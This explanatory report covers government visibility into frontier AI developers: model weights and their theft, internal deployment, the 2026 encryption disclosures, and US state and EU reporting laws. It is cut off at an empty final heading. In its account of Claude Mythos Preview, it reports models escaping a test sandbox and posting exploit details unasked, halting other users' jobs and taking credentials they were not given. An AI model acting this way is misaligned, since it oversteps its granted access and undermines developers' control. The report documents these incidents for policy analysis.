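# Government visibility into frontier AI developers and the security of their models

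## What frontier developers build and what outsiders know about it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Patience on AI*, the analyst Patience (2026) counts Muse Wonder as Meta's first frontier model. These companies' models write software, help with research, and find and exploit flaws in computer systems, so governments want to know what the models can do and who might get hold of them. Most of what governments know comes from the companies. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

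### Training and the weights file

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The weights start out more or less random. The developer feeds the network text, images or code, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then changes the same weights further. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones until the raw model becomes an assistant that can hold a conversation or debug a program.

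Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws apply once it reaches 10^26 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 50,000 such chips at full speed would take a little over three weeks.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints, partly so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Each of these is a working model. Someone who copied a late checkpoint would have most of the finished model's capabilities, and with the helpful-only version they would not have to get around refusals.

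The files sit on servers in the data centre where the developer trained the model. Some developers own their computing hardware and others rent it from a specialised provider, so a developer's most valuable asset may be on another company's premises. Few people need access to the files at this stage, only the staff who run the training and those who administer the machines.

### A small file and a large investment

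Meta's Muse Spark Open, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 816 billion parameters. The weights take up about 0.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 1.6 at two bytes, and either version fits on an ordinary external drive. Patience notes that the model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Developers of closed models seldom publish their models' sizes, but a study of securing model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) assumed that frontier models reach terabytes in size. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little more than two hours.

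Producing such a file costs far more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and company budgets have grown far beyond that. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company's compute spending also covers customers' requests and failed experiments, so it is not the price of one model. But a competitor starting from nothing would have to pay for failed experiments too.

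Developers spend the money to find the right numbers for the weights. RAND pointed out that reproducing a model's weights requires the chips, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them, but someone who copies the file needs none of these. To run the copy, a thief needs hardware for inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) and the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the file. RAND cited an estimate that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Much of the case for guarding weights starts from the fact that running a stolen copy takes much less than reproducing the model.

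### Internal use and release

Developers run inference on a model well before there is a product. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the company ever releases it. Staff have the model write code, run experiments and generate data for training other models. They send requests and receive outputs through an interface, so they can use the model without having the file that contains it. Most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted read access to the weights. RAND gives this as one reason why weights are easier to protect than the architecture, a much smaller piece of information that many engineers have to know.

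An incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and possessing its weights. In a test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained access to the open internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which it had not been asked to do. The incident was serious, but the computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and Anthropic reported that the model had shown no ability to reach them.

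When a developer releases a model, customers can use it through an interface, but the developer keeps the file of weights unless the model is open-weight, like Muse Spark Open. The file does become harder to isolate after release, because a commercial model has to be online almost all the time.

Customers also do not get quite the same model that staff use. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two configurations of one new model, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 went to selected partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that redirect certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). An ordinary customer therefore cannot find out what the model can do in the fields that worry governments most.

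### What each party knows by default

Several outside bodies try to examine frontier developers' work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, check developers' claims with whatever access the developers grant.

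Reporting laws and testing agreements change some of the entries below, but this is roughly how knowledge spreads without them:

| Stage | Developer | Government | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Compute, data, methods, test results on checkpoints | Little or nothing | Nothing | Rumour and outside estimates |
| Internal use | What the model does all day, and what goes wrong | What the developer volunteers | Nothing, apart from partners in early trials | Leaks |
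| Release | All of this, plus patterns of customer use | Published documents | Outputs, price, terms of use | System card, outsiders' tests of the product |

Even developers have an incomplete picture of what their models can do. During pretraining, a company tracks the loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text and helps to forecast how strong the model will be. The loss does not capture what post-training adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, describes three successive Claude Sonnet models that had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's internal index of capability. Developers therefore have to test the finished model, but the tests become less informative as models improve. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a periodic account of the dangers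 its models pose, most of the company's tests of autonomous work had hit their ceiling. Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its models could automate AI research.

Outsiders lack much simpler numbers, such as how much compute a model took to train. AI companies usually keep this secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had generally been too high. Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures either.

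The disclosure matters because lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy for capability. Caputo (2025) warned early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws were relying on the scale of pretraining just as developers turned to other methods. Pretraining showed signs of stalling at the time, but Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, which weakens part of his argument. His doubt about compute as a measure of capability was still sound. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked there that labs rarely share such data.

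Customers know a model's price and see its output. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Legislators can request information from developers by letter, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a reply. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from his office lists the questions the company had not fully answered: which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether the three incidents it had reported were the only ones, and whether it had disclosed the events to any government body. Officials elsewhere may have known more, but an elected legislator was evidently asking the company what the government knew.

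### Six weeks in the life of Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. The most capable model in Anthropic's risk report that month was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

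The public learned of Mythos by accident on 26 March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Fortune (2026) reviewed the material, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

By then, a few dozen significant incidents had occurred in internal use, by Anthropic's count. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. Others searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that the company had chosen not to give them. Anthropic also admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first used these versions. Its routine tests poorly imitated the long sessions on networked computers where the problems arose.

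Anthropic gave the model to some government organisations to test before publication. Testers can measure what a model can do by querying it, but this doesn't tell them what the model has been doing inside the company.

It would be unfair to count all 42 days as concealment, because the model was still changing. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and a card written in February would not have described the final one. Anthropic also published the card without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before. Mythos Preview is one of the better cases of disclosure to outsiders.

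Other information came out later or in less detail. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an internal "Model 2" in an August 2026 risk report. Its staff used the model heavily for coding and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. The risk report also revealed that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The figures Anthropic published in December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The newest scored 186.3 on the internal index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI also had an unreleased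 November model.

Even when a developer gives outside reviewers access, the public may not see the evidence they relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more information than the public can see, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but it would also suit a company that preferred not to disclose its work. How could a state see more of what these companies build and do, and what would it take to protect the models from theft and sabotage?

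## What state visibility means and the argument for it

State visibility is a public body's ability to find out what a developer's systems can do, how the developer uses them and how well it guards them. The information must arrive in time to affect decisions, and the body must have some way to check it and be able to act on it. Acting on it requires legal powers or influence, and staff who understand the information.

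In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers send safety information to governments, to each other and to independent experts. They used the similar term "regulatory visibility" for one aim of this scheme. They argued that officials cannot work out what rules for a technology should achieve if they cannot see how companies design and use it.

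State visibility overlaps with public transparency, which means publishing information for anyone to read. But a company will leave details out of a public document if they might help a competitor or an attacker, and officials often need those details.

An audit, in which an outside body checks a company against a standard, adds to state visibility only if officials can read the findings, which may go no further than the company's board. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States to self-regulation, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan,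 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Licensing goes further than visibility because it requires a developer to get permission to train or release a model. A licensing authority needs visibility to do its job, but a state can also have it without licensing anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes this arrangement. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them.

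### Three cases

Whether information is timely depends on the decision it informs. A system card published after a model's release comes too late for anyone deciding whether the release should go ahead, but it may be early enough for a government department deciding whether to buy the product. Outsiders can check parts of the card by testing the product, but they can't check its account of how the developer uses the model internally.

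Kolt and colleagues left open whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model crosses a capability threshold. A deadline tied to release is easier to enforce, but it would never require a report on a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Visibility requires that officials can check what a developer tells them, so a confidential briefing is not enough, even if it is timely. If a developer tells a minister that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and nobody in government can repeat the tests, the minister has learned only what the company believes or wants others to believe. An unverified warning may still be worth acting on when the precaution takes little effort and is sensible anyway, but an unverified reassurance is worth much less because the public bears the harm if it is wrong.

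A developer might give a full report, with logs and test data, to an agency that has no powers. Whether this gives the state useful visibility depends on whom the agency can tell. If it can warn the owners of vulnerable systems, publish a finding or pass the report to a body that can give orders, the report may change what happens. If it can only file the report, the state has the information but lacks visibility in any useful sense. OpenAI's version of CAISI could not block a release, but it would have some influence because developers would have to publish its findings and their response.

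### What a government would want to see

Each item is worth collecting only if it bears on a decision:

| Item | What officials would learn | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Planned compute, data, methods, location and timing | When to schedule tests, and whether the state has the staff and computers for them |
| Capabilities | Results of tests in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields | Whether to warn defenders or run further tests with secret data |
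| Internal use | Which unreleased models staff use, and what those models can reach | Whether safeguards should apply before release |
| Automation of AI research | How much of the work models do, and how far it speeds up progress | How soon to revise the rules, and whether to seek talks with other states |
| Incidents | Harms, near misses and their causes | Whether to warn other developers of the same fault |
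| Safeguards | What blocks misuse, how well it works and when it has failed | Whether to ask for stronger protection or restrict government use |
| Security | Breaches, and who can reach the weights | Whether to send help, or to assume that another state has the model |

Most of these items appear in Kolt and colleagues' lists. Under their proposal, developers would send details of training and development only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. The two categories are hard to separate in practice. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model a better product, so it would be useful to competitors.

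Their lists from 2024 have no entry for the automation of AI research. Two years later OpenAI called it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and asked for regular outside assessments of it, of internal deployments and of model security. But its proposal on incidents covers only those that involve "deployed models". If that means released models, the incidents during Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview would not be covered.

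### The argument and its first two premises

The case for state visibility has four premises:

1. Frontier developers hold information about risks to the public that others lack.
2. Their incentives to share it are incomplete.
3. Governments could do something useful with it.
4. The gain would exceed the cost.

If all four are true, a state should obtain the information, and compel companies to provide it where they won't volunteer it.

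OpenAI concedes much of the first premise, writing that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. As an example of regulators falling behind, Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

Developers may not understand their own models well, so some of what they report could be guesswork. Many of Anthropic's tests, for example, had hit their ceiling by February 2026. Reporting is still useful because governments know things that companies do not. OpenAI mentions classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies therefore have reason to hand over raw results along with their conclusions, since a specialist in a government laboratory may see the importance of a result that a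 company's engineers passed over.

The claim about incentives is harder to establish, because developers do volunteer a lot of information. Kolt and colleagues gave four reasons why developers might withhold it. A report can reveal trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and a company that reports alone takes risks that its competitors avoid.

Voluntary disclosure probably works best for discoveries about the outside world and worst for a company's own failures. A developer looks capable when it reports a flaw in other people's software, but careless when it reveals that it left its own safeguards off. The public learned of the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards for contractors only in August, about four months after it ended.

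Requiring developers to hand over the results of their safety tests may lead them to run fewer tests, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI would make the tests compulsory too, which helps, though a company could still choose easy ones. Kolt and colleagues also suggested penalties for false reports and legal protection for honest ones. The protection would have to be narrow, since a company should not escape liability for a disaster because it had mentioned the danger to an official. OpenAI itself opposes blanket protection from liability.

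### The encryption disclosures of late 2026

The claim that governments could act on what they learn was tested in practice at the end of 2026. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. Quantum computers could in theory solve both problems, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards, built on different mathematics, to replace these methods.

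Two separate findings that are easy to confuse became public within a week. One came from Anthropic, which on 30 November published papers describing a new attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company had shown the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November. The attack is far from practical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Shao that it would need something like "a computer much larger than the observable universe".

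The other finding concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US spy agency that also helps to protect classified and military networks, urged the operators of those networks to upgrade immediately. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting current systems, but did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Eight technology companies supported Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) the same day.

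Two of the eight then came forward as the source. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the papers of 30 November.

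The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises an account from unnamed sources of the New York Times, who said that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If so, one to two months passed between the first finding and the NSA's public call. At least one other company knew something beforehand. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, wrote "we were briefed on something" and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

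The NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap where they could not yet upgrade. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

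This case shows that a government can use what developers tell it, at least in circumstances this favourable. Cryptographers can check a mathematical attack without access to the model that found it. The NSA employs cryptographers, has a direct role in protecting the most sensitive networks, and had replacement standards ready to recommend. The companies also had good reason to come forward, because the flaw was not their fault. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would learn of a failure that a company preferred to keep quiet.

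Public communication went less well. On the day the NSA called for immediate upgrades, it also joined two other agencies in declaring that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both positions are defensible, because an adversary can store encrypted data now and read it later. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. After this disclosure, the most publicly consequential yet, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies of the voluntary commitments they had made in the White House accord.

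Some leading cryptographers grew worried after OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Without the private reports, officials could have inferred from those results that encryption might be next, but not which method had weakened. An agency needs to know that to decide what to replace first. Two and a half years before the weakening, Kolt and colleagues had listed the ability to compromise cryptographic systems among the things developers should report.

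### Whether governments have the expertise

Most of what a government would want to see is harder to check than a mathematical attack. An official who reads that a model speeds up research by some percentage has to know how the company measured the speedup and what it left out. Kolt and colleagues wanted any government recipient to have technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, secure handling of information, and independence. They called this combination a new "muscle" that governments would need to grow.

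OpenAI's answer is to give CAISI permanent legal status, secure funding, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers before evaluations become compulsory. The order makes sense, since an agency that can't evaluate a model would only delay it. But under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or hardware. Congress could then make the requirement largely ineffective by underfunding the agency. The lack of expertise is a good reason to introduce duties gradually, but officials should still collect reports in the meantime, because reading them is one way to gain that expertise.

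### The costs

Critics of frontier regulation suspect that large developers want it because they would help write rules that they could afford to follow but smaller rivals couldn't. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a November plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". The plan included outside testing and government power to block risky training.

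The charge is stronger against licensing than against reporting, because a licensing requirement can keep a competitor out of the market. A reporting duty that applies only to the most capable models falls on companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on development, and the paperwork costs little by comparison.

Capture can also happen through information and staff, and visibility is more vulnerable to this kind. An agency that depends on the companies for its data and takes their engineers on temporary postings, as OpenAI suggests, may come to see risks as the companies do. Two of Kolt's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did the work there too. These ties explain why the ability to check the companies' information matters so much, though they don't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress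 did that while CAISI was still learning to evaluate models properly, the agency's oversight would replace the companies' enforceable duties before it was ready.

Governments may also misuse what they learn. In the encryption case, for example, the NSA intercepts communications, so a weakness in widely used encryption is valuable to it. Its public call for upgrades suggests that it put defence first this time, but it could still exploit the weakness against anyone slow to upgrade, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

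Kolt and colleagues recognised that recipients might misuse reports and suggested that developers send the most dangerous information to only some agencies. This limits how many people could misuse or leak it. Restricting recipients does not help when the agency best able to understand a finding is also the one most tempted to use it. A legal limit on how long an agency may keep a flaw secret from those who could fix it would address that problem more directly. Other countries have a related complaint, because the companies' statement mentions reports only to the US government, while people everywhere rely on the same encryption.

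Another objection is that the effort should go into societal resilience instead, which means making hospitals, banks, power grids and software harder to damage, whoever attacks them and with whichever model. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. As Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "American labs are not the only research labs", and resilience measures such as post-quantum encryption, unlike visibility, also protect against discoveries made in laboratories that American officials can't enter.

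But the same episode suggests that resilience depends partly on visibility. The new standards had existed since 2024, and organisations were replacing the old ones on a schedule that ran into the 2030s. Then in December the government learned how urgent the work had become. Reporting also costs little compared with replacing the world's encryption, so a state can fund it without giving up much resilience. Kapoor and colleagues' point has more weight where officials can afford only a few extra specialists, who may do more good helping hospitals to upgrade than reading another company's test results.

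## What the law makes developers report

For a little under fifteen months from October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the developers of the largest American models to report to the federal government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the models performed in adversarial safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, a figure Illinois later used too, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

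In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that created the reporting duty. He could end the duty without Congress because it existed only under that order. Congress has not passed a replacement.

### State laws and the European rules

State legislators began to fill the gap, but their more ambitious bills failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a much less demanding law about disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the bills that became law match what the industry already does.

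Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained of its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version modelled on California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

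The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU. A separate Code of Practice explains how to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter contains most of the detail on reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta has not. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide that METR published for laboratory staff, explains that Meta therefore has to show the European Commission that it complies by other means (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

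The three state laws define two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table draws on an archive copy of California's law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of that state's law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

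| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, safety frameworks from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | As California | As California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, plus smaller ones the Commission designates |
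| Published | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, plus audit findings | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| Sent to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually quarterly | As California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | As New York | Full framework and a report on each model |
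| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against risk staff, anonymous internal channel, right to sue | No provision in the act | No retaliation against risk staff, anonymous internal channel | No retaliation under the Code, and EU whistleblower law since August 2026 |

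The states also differ in when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, the term all three states use for an event that the developer must report. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York and Illinois rule makes it harder for a company to put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

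A fine of $1 million is trivial for these companies. Anthropic spends that much on computing about every 13 minutes, at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026. The state fines for unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue must report an incident within the same deadline as Google, but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to do so.

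### If someone copies the weights

Suppose a developer's security team finds that an intruder has copied the complete weights of the developer's best model to an outside server. The intruder is gone, and nobody has been harmed.

In California, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt as a result. The first item in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Lawyers might dispute whether that condition applies to all three events, but on any reading it applies to exfiltration, which comes immediately before it. Kodama and Chen read the clause the same way.

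The legislature seems to have left out other harms deliberately. SB 53's whistleblower protections separately define a critical safety incident to also include weight theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". If the reporting duty used that wording, a developer could hardly avoid reporting the theft of its weights, since they are among its most valuable property. But the wider definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

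SB 53's emergency rule does not help either. A developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities once it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. A theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the 24-hour duty begins only after the first injury. A court might read the rule more broadly, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, but a developer's lawyers would have good grounds for advising that it need not report the theft.

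New York and Illinois copied the injury condition word for word, so the developer would not have to report the theft in either state. New York could require such reports without new legislation, because the office that administers its act can add reporting requirements. California and Illinois would probably have to amend their laws.

Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU AI Office within five days, even if nobody was harmed. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of model weights. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause.

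A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could more easily argue that it need not report the theft of a model file. The AI Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but defines them by their consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Meta could claim that a theft without visible consequences does not qualify, though the AI Office could answer that losing control of the file is itself serious harm to property.

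Executive Order 14110 might also have revealed the theft. It set no special deadline for reporting incidents, but it required developers to keep the federal government informed about who possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. Today an American company that has signed the Code would have to tell the EU about the theft, but none of these laws would require it to tell the federal government, California, New York or Illinois. Most companies would presumably call the FBI anyway. But government visibility should not depend on that, since a company raising money or negotiating a government contract would have reasons to wait.

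Some limit on what developers must report is defensible. "Unauthorised access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and an agency that received reports of every such event would soon stop reading them. A narrower clause covering only the copying of complete or nearly complete weights out of the developer's control would avoid this problem.

Another defect of the injury condition is that a developer might never learn that its stolen model contributed to an injury. The developer can check its logs when customers misuse a model through its interface, but it has no logs from a thief's computers. If the thief used the model two years later to help poison a water supply and people died, the duty to report might never take effect.

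The result is different if the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. In all three states, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count as a critical safety incident without any injury, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. State officials might therefore learn that a model has escaped before they learn that a foreign intelligence service has stolen one.

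### Which models count

SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold to identify both frontier developers and the models that most of their duties cover. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But the safety framework, the reports on new models, the summaries on internal use and the incident reports all concern "frontier models", which excludes any model below the threshold.

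If a developer releases five models in a year, one trained with 3×10^26 operations and four with 6×10^25 each, it has to publish a report on the first model only. If one of the other four caused several deaths, SB 53 would encourage but not require the developer to report it. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties have the same limit.

Anthropic may be in roughly this position, since it has said that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and the law covers its most capable models but not most of its others.

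The state definitions count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model pretrained with 8×10^25 operations would cross the threshold after another 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning. This prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. The smaller Claude models still fall below the threshold because, according to backslashN, Anthropic's figures already include post-training.

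According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

Officials can't easily tell which models fall within the law. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and outside estimates are unreliable. New York and Illinois could require this figure, because their agencies decide what large developers must include in their disclosure statements. Without the compute figure, an agency that receives no report can't tell whether nothing reportable happened or the model fell just below the threshold.

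Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, Anthropic deserves some credit for the proposal, though the paperwork would be a greater burden for rivals with little revenue.

Lowering the threshold would work for a while. Nesov guesses that the training improvements of 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute, and that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations to train. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build its equal with about 10^26. Two more gains of that size would bring the figure down to about 3×10^25 and then to about 10^25. The new threshold would then miss a model as strong as Fable 5, as the present one may now.

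Legislators could also use a different measure to decide which developers the law covers. One option is pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers use to set voluntary limits on their progress. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to greatly improve a model without changing the figure that brought it under the law.

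A better fix would be to require any developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold to report serious incidents involving any of its models, including those below it. SB 53's whistleblower provisions already work this way, since they apply to frontier developers but cover dangers from any of their foundation models. A newcomer efficient enough to stay below the threshold would still not have to report, so legislators would need a lower threshold or a power like the European Commission's to designate companies individually.

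California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered. The changes would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

### What the duties have yielded

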